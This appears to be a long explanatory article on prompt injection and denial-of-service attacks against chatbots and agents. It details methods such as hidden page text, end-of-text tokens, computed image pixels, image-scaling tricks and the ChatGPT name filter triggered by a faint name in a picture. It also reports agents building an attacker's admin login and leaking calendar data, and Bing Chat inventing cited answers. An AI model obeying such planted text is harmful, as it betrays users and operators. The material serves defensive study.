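# Planted text and images that stop AI chatbots and agents

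## How outside text and images reach a chatbot, and what can stop it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use such a model to hold a conversation. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a browser or a file reader. Both chatbots and agents take in a lot of material that their users didn't create, such as web pages, emails, PDFs and pictures. The people who create this material can plant text or images in it for a model to read.

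Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a model should treat as material to work on changes what the model or its system does. Sometimes the attacker is the person typing. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term direct prompt injection for this case, in which the user adds instructions of their own to the more trusted ones from the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection the attacker stays out of the chat and works through content that the model fetches or sees. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who has a model score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. (David C is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and wrote in December 2025. The title refers to an older attack on databases, for which a complete fix exists.)

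Some attackers only want the model to stop working. Denial of service means keeping legitimate users from a service, not necessarily stealing or changing anything, and NIST lists several ways to do this to a language model through outside content. In some cases all it takes is a planted string, a piece of text that someone puts where a model will read it to set off a known reaction.

### One request, step by step

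Suppose a user gives a chatbot a link to a council's website and asks when the bins go out. The model receives this question after the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the job and the tools, and after any earlier turns of the chat. Everything the model has for one reply, including whatever it fetches, is its context. The chat appears on screen as separate messages, but Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, part of a course for developers, explains that the software joins them into a single prompt. The model has no memory of the conversation, so it "reads it in full every time". It reads text as tokens, which are often a word or part of one.

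Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes how Claude fetches a page. The model decides when it needs a page and writes a request for the address. Anthropic's servers then retrieve the full text, extracting it if the file is a PDF, and add it to the context. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000, so the user's dozen words may be a very small part of what the model reads. Developers can cap the length of the retrieved text, restrict the tool to listed sites, or limit the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default. The tool also refuses any address that has not already appeared in the conversation or in earlier results. This makes it harder to smuggle data out, but it does not block planted text on a page the user has asked for.

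Some agents work from screenshots, so the words reach them as part of an image. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, notes in *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025) that a picture can carry text in plain sight or in a form that a model picks up better than a person does. One attack it lists uses an image whose hidden instruction appears only after the system scales the picture down.

The model then generates one token at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. It stops when it produces a reserved token that marks the end or when it reaches a limit. If it is working as an agent and has called a tool, the software adds the tool's result to the context and runs the model again, perhaps dozens of times in one task.

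One kind of filter, a safety classifier, is a separate model that judges inputs or outputs and can block them or cut off a reply. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company runs classifiers while a reply is streaming to the user, so the reply can be cut off after a few words. A hard-coded filter is a cruder, fixed rule that blocks a reply when a listed word or phrase appears, whatever its meaning. Such rules for a time stopped ChatGPT from writing certain people's names. NIST warns that model-based detectors are open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Any filter also produces some false positives, which are harmless requests or texts that it wrongly blocks. Someone who wants to end other people's sessions aims to cause these errors, which filter designers try to keep rare.

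### One sequence and no dependable boundary

Chat software uses reserved tokens to mark where the system prompt ends and where a user's turn begins. But a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it, and the markers are cues that a model has learned to use in training. The same guide notes that if the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A fetched page is part of this sequence, in the same kind of words as the instructions. David C argues that a language model has no underlying distinction between instructions and data, and that training it to favour instructions, or highlighting the data, adds a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

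A language model's control channel, the path by which it receives commands, also carries all its other input. The American telephone network once had the same problem. In the 1960s, commands to an exchange travelled along the same line as callers' voices, and a tone of 2,600 hertz was one of those commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) retells how the phone hacker John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right note, and how people who knew the trick got free calls from pay phones. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but this dealt with only one trick at a time. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 solved the problem by giving commands a separate channel, so callers could no longer control an exchange by whistling into the phone.

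Nobody has managed to separate commands from data in language models the way telephone networks did. Schneier on Security explains that people want the material a model reads to affect what it does. A model that could take no direction from a letter, for example, could not draft the reply the letter calls for. Filtering is also difficult because, as CERT.at points out, almost any English sentence can be an instruction, so a network filter has no distinctive code to look for. But unlike a telephone exchange, which always obeyed control tones, a model may ignore an instruction it reads in a web page, and good models often do.

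How well do they keep track of who wrote what when nobody is trying to fool them? Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, took 300 editing jobs and gave them to 20 models. Each job had a request, a pasted text, and then a casual remark from the user on the next line, which asked for nothing. The models were supposed to return the edited text. Every one of them sometimes worked the remark into it, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. In one case "I barely slept last night" came back as part of a technical question, reworded to fit. The results for the three frontier models in the group, with and without markers around the pasted text, were these:

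| Model | Remark on the next line | Markers around the pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% |

An extra blank line gave no significant improvement in any model. Markers helped 19 of the 20, and when Panthi and colleagues also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers, the rate for these three fell to zero. The models mistook the user's words for material, which is the reverse of prompt injection, and the test had no attacker who might forge a marker. Still, it is good evidence that a model may miss a boundary that is obvious to the person typing.

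*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument that no amount of training will fully close the gap. It considers a model that turns trusted and untrusted text into vectors, or lists of numbers, in one shared space. If a vector is equally likely to come from either source, even the best possible method of guessing its source has an error rate of ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sets of vectors differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the guess is wrong one time in a hundred. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap, and raw tokens always overlap because the word "the" gets the same vector in a system prompt as in a web page.

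Pant and colleagues assume but do not prove the overlap deeper in the network, where the surrounding text has altered each vector. They also argue that finite training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content. The result rules out a guarantee, but a model could still be nearly always right. It also does not apply to designs that enforce the separation from outside the model, for instance by letting ordinary software decide whether a tool call may go ahead. The theory covers refusals, so it applies to making a model stop as much as to making it misbehave.

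### Six instructions on a page about bins

In September 2026 Adrian Saxton, who runs a system of several AI agents at home, built a fake council web page and asked the system about it (Saxton, 2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*). A human visitor saw collection days and an annual subscription of £52. The page also contained six instructions for AI readers to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell the user that the subscription was free.

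Saxton put one instruction in each of six places:

| Place on the page | Did it reach the model? |
|---|---|
| A comment in the page's HTML code | No |
| The alternative text of an image | No |
| A block that the page's styling hides | Yes |
| White text on a white background | Yes |
| An element one pixel in size | Yes |
| A visible note addressed to AI assistants | Yes |

This happened because a program that reduces a page to text keeps the text in the HTML and ignores the styling that makes words white, tiny or invisible. The program dropped the comment and the image description because it didn't treat them as text. The other four instructions reached the model looking just like the collection days. Another extractor might well keep image descriptions, so the count of four is specific to this setup.

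Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like the system's scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the right price and days, reported the four instructions as untrusted text, and did not act on them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, sent mail and extra agents and found none. Saxton does not rely on this result, and writes that "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". The test also covered only one page on one person's system, and five of the six requests were the sort of thing a careful model should find suspicious.

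None of the six instructions tried to end the session, so the result may not apply to instructions that do. A model still processes an instruction it doesn't follow. A classifier or phrase filter may process it too, and can react to the words whether or not the model follows the instruction.

### Five ways a session can fail

| What happens | Which component acts | What the user sees | Did the model have to obey anything? |
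|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines in words | The model | A normal reply that says no | Sometimes. It may follow a planted order to stop, or judge the material too risky by itself |
| A safety classifier cuts the reply | A separate model that watches inputs or outputs | A reply that breaks off, or a refusal notice | No |
| A hard-coded filter matches a phrase | A fixed rule in the surrounding software | An error, or a reply that breaks off | No, though a filter that checks only replies needs the model to write the phrase |
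| A reserved token ends the text | The software that reads the model's output | An empty or shortened reply | Yes, if a planted instruction asks the model to write the token |
| The model works without end | The model, and the loop that keeps calling it | A long wait, a large bill, or a stop at some limit | Yes, if a planted instruction sets the task |

The last two come from NIST, which cites demonstrations of both. In one, an injected prompt makes the model begin every sentence with the end-of-text token, so the user gets nothing. In the other, a short prompt gives the model a slow or looping task to finish before it answers. NIST also describes a partial failure, in which an attacker plants text saying that the model may not use its search tool. The session continues, but without the function the user came for.

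Users will find these failures hard to tell apart, but developers get more information. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the codes returned with each reply, which indicate a natural ending, a length limit, a tool loop that has run too many rounds, a full context, or a refusal. When a classifier intervenes, the code is a refusal and another field gives the policy area, but when the model declines in its own words, the reply is ordinary text. A classifier's refusal technically counts as a successful response, so Anthropic cautions developers that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. An attack that triggers these refusals could therefore stop a service from answering many customers without raising its error rate.

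The last column of the table matters most to defenders. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages helps against attacks that work only if the model follows those instructions. It does little against attacks that trigger a classifier or a phrase rule, because the right input sets these off whatever the model does. The test string that stopped Claude also didn't depend on the model following instructions.

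### Why a stop can last

A person whose reply has broken off will usually try again in the same chat, and often that fails too. By default, Anthropic's interface keeps no record of a conversation between requests, so the application sends the full history each time. If the offending text came in with a web page in the third turn, the classifier processes it again in every later turn, even if the user has moved on to a different question.

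Anthropic therefore tells developers to reset the context after such a refusal, by removing or rewording the turn that caused it or by clearing the history, and says that continuing without a reset will lead to more refusals. Retrying the same request on the same model usually fails too, but a different Claude model may accept it. Little is lost in a short chat, but an agent three hours into a job may lose everything it had gathered, and if it starts again and fetches the same page, it will probably stop at the same place.

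Clearing the chat may not be enough to remove a planted string if the agent keeps notes between sessions, because the string could be saved in those notes and loaded again later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine search can corrupt its long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later.

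## 2022 to 2024: the first attacks through text and pictures

In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter how to get GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from before ChatGPT, to ignore a user's request. Goodside asked it to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore that request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks and an instruction to keep translating.

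Simon Willison, a British programmer, named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took the name from SQL injection, in which someone types part of a database command into a box meant for, say, a username, and the database runs it. Software built on GPT-3 was open to a similar attack because developers made each prompt by adding the user's text to their own instructions. OpenAI may have known about the flaw for months. The security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it privately reported the flaw on 3 May and that OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day.

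The stakes looked fairly small at the time. Willison got GPT-3 to reveal the developer's part of a prompt, and expected startups to want to keep such prompts secret. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten the president and accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer. In these cases the attackers typed the text themselves, and the harm fell on whoever had built the bot or written the prompt.

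The lack of a reliable fix bothered Willison. Databases can receive commands and data separately, and Willison hoped that language models could do the same. But one OpenAI model already took instructions and input in separate fields and was still vulnerable. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, but another user found a way around that. Using a second model to look for attacks isn't reliable either, because the planted text can include a message for the detector. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison argued that a defence that works 99% of the time only delays attackers, since anyone who can write a sentence can keep trying. Developers would also have to start again with every new model, because it might interpret the same prompt differently. By April 2023, Willison thought that separate channels were extremely difficult, if not impossible,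 to build with the existing kind of model.

### Five ways to spoil Bing Chat

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection that February. The user was now the victim, and the attacker could be anyone whose text the model retrieved. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In Microsoft's Edge browser it could sit in a sidebar and read the page the user had open, so Greshake and colleagues put instructions in the HTML comments of pages stored on their own computers. (Bing Chat read these comments. The extractor in Saxton's 2026 test dropped them.)

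Most of the paper concerns data theft, fraud and disinformation, but it also defines availability attacks, another term for denial of service. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated five such attacks, all on Bing Chat.

One attack gave Bing Chat the slow or looping task on NIST's list, and the chatbot often timed out without answering. This wasted the company's computing power as well as the user's time.

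Another attack, also on NIST's list, used the end-of-text token to silence Bing Chat. Twitter users had noticed that the chatbot could not finish a sentence containing this token. When a planted instruction exploited this, Bing Chat often returned search results as links with no text.

Blocking a single capability was less reliable. An instruction not to use the search tool worked often but not consistently. Greshake and colleagues also tried asking for less helpful answers.

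The remaining two attacks spoiled searches while the assistant seemed to be working. In one, the planted text made Bing Chat replace each letter of its search query with a lookalike character. Bing Chat displayed its queries, and the altered query looked normal on screen but brought back useless results. Sometimes Bing Chat then made up an answer and cited an unrelated page. In the other attack, the planted text made it insert invisible characters throughout the search results before answering from them. This took a long time and could also lead to invented summaries, unless the article's address contained enough words for a good guess. Users may well believe a false answer with a citation, though they would notice if the assistant stayed silent.

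Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks worked, because they thought this was hard to do in an open-ended chat, so the evidence supports only rough terms such as "often" and "sometimes". They report that the attacks were easy to write. Many worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, and in most cases the instruction stayed in force for the rest of the session. In a separate test, a mock assistant built on GPT-4 saved part of an injection in its notes and followed it again after a reset, when the user asked it to read them. That injection only made the assistant talk like a pirate. Greshake and colleagues warned that a denial-of-service attack could persist in the same way, but did not demonstrate one.

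All five attacks required the model to follow the planted text. Bing Chat had a filter that ended the chat if a user typed a known jailbreak (text that tries to get a model to drop its rules), but it did not react to the same kind of text in a web page. Greshake and colleagues saw this as a gap in the defences, and for most attacks it was. But it also meant that a stranger's web page could not end the chat by setting off the filter. If a company filters fetched pages too, and the filter still ends the chat, a page containing a known jailbreak could do so.

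Denial of service has since gained more attention in its own right. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) sorts attacks into three groups, one of which covers denial of service and attacks on watermarks.

### Readable words and computed pixels

An attacker can put the text of an attack in a picture. The model transcribes the words, which then become like any other text in its context. The words can be very faint, because the model receives colours as numbers and can detect differences that a person overlooks. Goodside later used a faint name in an image to stop ChatGPT. An attacker needs only an image editor for this, but the model must be able to read text in images.

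In 2023 many models that accepted images handled them poorly. Greshake and colleagues had some success attacking LLaVA, a small open model. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) found that adding words to a picture did not work as an attack on LLaVA or on PandaGPT, another open model. Commercial chatbots were already vulnerable, however. *Unbridled Icarus* (2024), a survey of the risks of image inputs, cites a 2023 post by Rehberger on prompt injection through an image in Google's chatbot Bard.

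Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned to a different method, in which the attacker computes small changes to the pixels. These changes need not look like anything. Suppose the attacker wants the model to give the reply y whenever someone asks about the picture x. The task is to find a change to the pixels, δ, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L( M(q, x + δ), y )

Here M(q, x + δ) is the model's output for a question q and the altered picture, and L measures how far that output is from the reply the attacker wants. The attacker runs the model, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would reduce L, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and repeats this many times. Since the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, they use likely questions. The calculation requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has a copy of the model, including the numbers it learned in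 training, and can trace each pixel's effect through it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this access to LLaVA and PandaGPT, and one graphics card, to alter pictures and sound recordings. One doctored recording made PandaGPT reply with a phishing message when asked to describe the sound. In a second type of attack, which they call dialog poisoning, the file makes the model state in its first reply that it will follow some instruction. That reply stays in the context, so the model keeps following the instruction. One picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate this way. The model could still answer questions about a doctored picture's contents, so the user might not suspect the file, but the instruction was visible in the first reply.

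These attacks were proofs of concept. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on how much the pixels could change, reported no success rates and did not test whether a picture made for one model worked on another.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) computed images intended to make a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA reply with a fixed sentence advertising a malicious download, copy the user's text into an email command, or answer harmful requests. This required white-box access to the model. To produce the image for the fixed sentence, they used 52,000 ordinary instructions and up to 12 hours of computing on one data-centre chip. They then tested it on 1,000 instructions they had kept back, counting only an exact match as a success.

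Colour values in a picture run from 0 to 255, and Bailey and colleagues limited how far any value could move:

| Largest change allowed | Fixed sentence | User's text copied into an email command | Harmful request answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Original picture | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The attack worked with changes that people can barely see, but broke down somewhere between 4 and 2. The fixed-sentence image came close to a denial-of-service attack because it made the model give the same irrelevant reply whatever the user asked, though none of these images was meant for that purpose.

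Another image was meant to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. This was harder. With no limit on the changes to the image, 85% of the answers fitted the false location, and the model named the Tiber as the river beside the tower. With a limit of 32, 40% of the answers fitted, and with a limit of 4, none did.

Bailey and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls one picture on a web page that the assistant views as a screenshot. They simulated the picture with a square patch. When the patch stayed in one place, covering 7% of the image was enough for a 95% success rate with the fixed sentence. When its position varied, as it probably would on a real screen, it had to cover about half the image to do as well.

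The images did not transfer to other models. Images computed for LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, another open model, and so did images computed for BLIP-2 when tested on LLaVA. An image computed for both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. It did move BLIP-2's output somewhat closer to the target sentence, and Bailey and colleagues suggest that computing an image for more models at once might help. They also note that other researchers had made images that transferred, but those images changed how a model identified the contents of a picture and did not carry instructions.

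In 2023, computed pixels worked well against an open model the attacker knew, but hardly at all against an unknown one. Commercial companies generally don't give out copies of their models, although many applications run on open ones. A simple defence is to add random noise to an incoming image or compress it as a JPEG, which may destroy finely tuned changes. In a preliminary test, though, the patches that worked in any position largely survived both. These patches had developed recognisable shapes, including text and objects, which noise and compression leave intact.

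These results come from small models whose successors read and follow instructions far better, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's assistants. Researchers have continued to attack models with computed pixels, for example to make images that lengthen a model's replies. But as models became able to read text in images, adding words to an image became the more practical attack, because it doesn't require a copy of the model and may work on several models at once.

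### Screenshots and scaled-down images since 2025

Perplexity's Comet is an AI browser, a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them using the accounts the user is logged in to. It lets the user take a screenshot and ask about it. In October 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, showed that Comet would follow instructions that a person could barely see in the screenshot. They suspect that the browser extracted the words and passed them to the model without distinguishing them from the user's question. The attack worked only if the user took a screenshot of the page.

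Fellou, another AI browser, partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. When a user asked it to open a page, it immediately sent the page's text to the model, even if the user had not asked for a summary. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was planning its own agent. They demonstrated the attacks but gave no success rates. AI browsers still had trouble with prompt injection in 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that in June the security company LayerX got around the safeguards of several, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

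Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack, of a kind on CERT.at's list, in which the words appear only after the user's picture is shrunk, unlike faint words, which are already in it. Many systems shrink large images before giving them to the model. Each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of several pixels in the large one (16 in one common method), and some count much more than others. An attacker can adjust the pixels that count most so that the large image looks harmless and the small one contains readable words.

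This combines the two approaches from 2023. The attacker computes pixels that the scaling software turns into ordinary words, which the model then reads. The attack therefore works on commercial models that the attacker has no copy of. Trail of Bits, a security company, did have to send test patterns to each product to find out how it scaled images. It demonstrated the attack on several Google products, including the Gemini web chat, Google Assistant on an Android phone and a command-line tool for programmers, and on Genspark, another company's AI agent. In the command-line tool, one uploaded image was enough to get the user's calendar data sent to an attacker's email address.

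The calendar theft also depended on a setting that let the agent use its tools without asking the user. Trail of Bits recommends that systems require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. It also advises developers to limit the size of uploads so that images don't need to be shrunk, or else to show users the image the model will receive. Confirmation may prevent theft, but it doesn't help against an attack that only stops the model from working, because there is no action for the user to confirm.

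Coding agents are a newer target. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports on tests by DeepKeep, which sells AI security products. DeepKeep put images with hidden words in a public code repository and had a model use the repository for a programming job. In one test, the developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also built a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. The attack worked on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2. According to DeepKeep, models that would flag and refuse an instruction in plain text followed it when it came in an image. DeepKeep also found that tilting or distorting the words got them past software that scans images for text, while the models could still read them. *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood,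 2026), published the same month, reports on an image file that could lead coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

DeepKeep's success rates varied between models, but Davison gives no figures, and newer models have since replaced all four. DeepKeep's finding about tilted words may stay relevant longer, because a scanner that is worse at recognizing text than the model it protects will miss some of the text that the model can recognize.

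### What the vendors measure

Anthropic publishes success rates for attacks on its own models. The most relevant here are for browsers and for computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical screen. The table combines figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, for Mythos Preview from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on that model, and for Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A dash marks a missing figure.

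| Model and setting | Success rate with the model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser, attacker adapts over 100 attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview, graphical screen, one attempt | 0.43% | – |
| Mythos Preview, browser | 0.68% | – |
| Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |

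The tests differ, so the table doesn't show one continuous trend. But the two single-attempt figures for a graphical screen are comparable, and they improved roughly fortyfold from Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to Mythos Preview.

Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can keep trying. Opus 4.6 resisted most single attacks on a graphical screen, but an attacker with 200 attempts would probably get through even with the safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, the attack success rate against the same model was 0% over 200 attempts, so a single score for a model can be misleading. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro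 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports that in Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of this kind.

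None of these figures measures attacks through images separately. The computer-use results are probably the closest guide, because an agent that works from screenshots receives most planted text as part of a picture, but a browser agent may read the same words from the page's code. DeepKeep's claim that words in an image fool models more easily than plain text therefore remains untested on the newest models. Testing it would require giving a model the same instructions in both forms.

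The figures are also a poor measure of denial of service. Opus 5's 0% depends on two added layers: one scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. An attack that triggers either layer presumably counts as a failure. If the agent then abandons the job, the user still loses the work, but the success rate in the table would not include that loss.

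## 2023 to 2025: the names that stopped ChatGPT

From 2023 into 2025, ChatGPT had a hard-coded filter that ended a chat when certain people's names came up. OpenAI apparently added it to prevent false statements about those people or to protect their privacy. But outsiders could also use it to end someone else's chat if they could get ChatGPT to read and repeat one of the names.

### The mayor's complaint

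In 2005 Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. He discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. ChatGPT later gave accounts of the affair that got many of the names, dates and places right, but falsely added that Hood had spent 30 months in jail for the bribery. In April 2023 Hood, by then mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, announced plans to sue OpenAI for defamation.

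Accounts of how this ended differ. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI resolved the case that same month by agreeing to filter out the false statements within the 28 days Hood had allowed. Willison (2024), in a blog note under the same title, calls this an out-of-court settlement. Hood told The Courier, a newspaper in Victoria, that OpenAI ignored his lawyers' first letter, then sent an aggressive reply that relied on a disclaimer on its website, and "took no responsibility whatsoever". But OpenAI did change ChatGPT, so that the newer version described Hood's role correctly and the older version returned an error message when someone asked about his past. These changes reduced the damages he could win, and a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, so he dropped the case. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation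 Management in the ChatGPT Era*, date his decision to about February 2024.

OpenAI may well have changed ChatGPT in April 2023 without reaching any agreement with Hood. His first-hand account makes "settlement" a doubtful description.

According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a reader commented about a month after Hood's threat that ChatGPT broke on Hood's name, and Ars Technica ran into the same problem in mid-2023. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, asked OpenAI to erase his data after finding that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. Binns and Edwards write that OpenAI responded with what Hanff took to be a filter on his name as well. Hanff thought this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it doesn't seem to have done.

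### Six names

On 26 November 2024, someone asked on Reddit about the name "David Mayer", and by the weekend many people were trying to get ChatGPT to say it. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), ChatGPT would begin to answer the question "Who is David Mayer?", then stop partway, delete the text it had already shown and display the message "I'm unable to produce a response." The chat then ended, and users had to open a new window to continue, as Tangermann notes in *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name “David Mayer”*.

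Users soon found other names with the same effect, and 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* confirmed two of them, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. The list that circulated in early December had six names:

| Name | Who it probably meant | Known complaint or request |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over the false jail story |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor at George Washington University | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him |
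| Guido Scorza | Member of Italy's data protection authority | Wrote in 2023 about getting ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | None, and says he never asked for a block |
| David Faber | Presenter on the business channel CNBC | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None known |

Many people guessed that "David Mayer" referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. De Rothschild denied asking for anything to be removed, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". Another candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023.

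The block on "David Mayer" ended within days, but the other five names still stopped ChatGPT. Techdirt found the block gone on Monday 2 December, and *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports that the problem appeared to be over by Tuesday. OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. It told The New York Times (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024) that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection, but it would not discuss individual cases.

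### A rule outside the model

OpenAI's statement about a tool and tests by users and journalists both suggest that something other than the language model stopped the chats.

The disappearing text shows that the model had begun to answer rather than refuse. 404 Media also reports that the chat ended when a user gave ChatGPT the name spelled backwards and asked it to read the letters from right to left. The name was not in the prompt, so the filter must have caught it in the reply. 404 Media also found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. The filter may have checked prompts as well, but one that checked only replies would also end the chat whenever the model repeated the name from the question, as models often do.

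The exact spelling mattered. IFLScience got ChatGPT to say "David Meyer" without trouble. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* that ChatGPT understood the name in encoded form. The user concluded that the filter was part of the application.

The best evidence is that the names stopped only the ChatGPT apps. They had no effect when Ars Technica tried them through OpenAI's API, which lets developers use its models in their own software, or in the Playground, OpenAI's site for developer testing.

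This rules out a popular theory that the name was a "glitch token", a token that appeared so rarely in training that the model responds erratically to it. The model processes text as tokens in both the app and the API, so a glitch token should cause trouble in both. "David" and "Mayer" are also common words, and a glitch token would not explain why the app always showed the same prepared error message.

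The evidence also rules out the possibility that the model itself judged the subject too risky. A model that does so normally declines in its own words, and it would hardly start answering because one vowel in the name changed. The Wall Street Journal compares the filter to a rule from an earlier era of computing that deletes the reply and prints an error if the name appears.

ChatGPT gave no useful explanation. After the fix, The New York Times asked it why it had been unable to say Mayer's name, and it answered that it could normally mention any name. When The Independent, Cuthbertson's newspaper, asked a similar question, ChatGPT suggested privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets. Nothing indicates that the model had any information about the filter, so these answers are probably guesses.

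### Goodside's equation

Goodside, who had publicised the first attacks on GPT-3 two years earlier, showed how someone could use the filter against another person. He took a picture of a math equation and added the name "David Mayer" in a light, barely legible font. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica points out that the user might not understand why, since they would see an ordinary equation and an error message that did not mention a name.

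Putting words in an image was a known technique by then. This picture worked if the model included the name in its reply, which it might do just by describing the picture. Unlike the attacks on Bing Chat, the picture did not need to contain an instruction.

The attack might have failed if the model had solved the equation without mentioning the faint text, because a filter on replies would then have had nothing to match. Ars Technica does not report what Goodside asked ChatGPT or how often the picture worked, so the demonstration doesn't show that the attack was reliable, only that it was possible. The picture would have stopped working once OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer".

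Zoeller (2024) also warned on 1 December, in *The Curious Case of David Mayer, the man ChatGPT cannot name*, that the consequences of the block could be "weaponized". An attacker could use the block to waste a user's time or make a tool look broken, but not to steal anything.

### The prediction about web pages

Ars Technica also predicted that ChatGPT would probably be unable to answer questions about the Ars Technica article, because it listed the names, and that a site owner could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding one of the names to it. Ars Technica did not test either prediction.

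At least one person tried the first of these. In a forum thread called *Want to stop chatGPT from crawling your website?*, a user described asking ChatGPT to read the article. The reply broke off, as predicted, but seemed complete when the user returned to the chat several hours later. New replies still broke off if they contained any of the names. Perhaps the model had finished its answer and the filter had stopped only the display.

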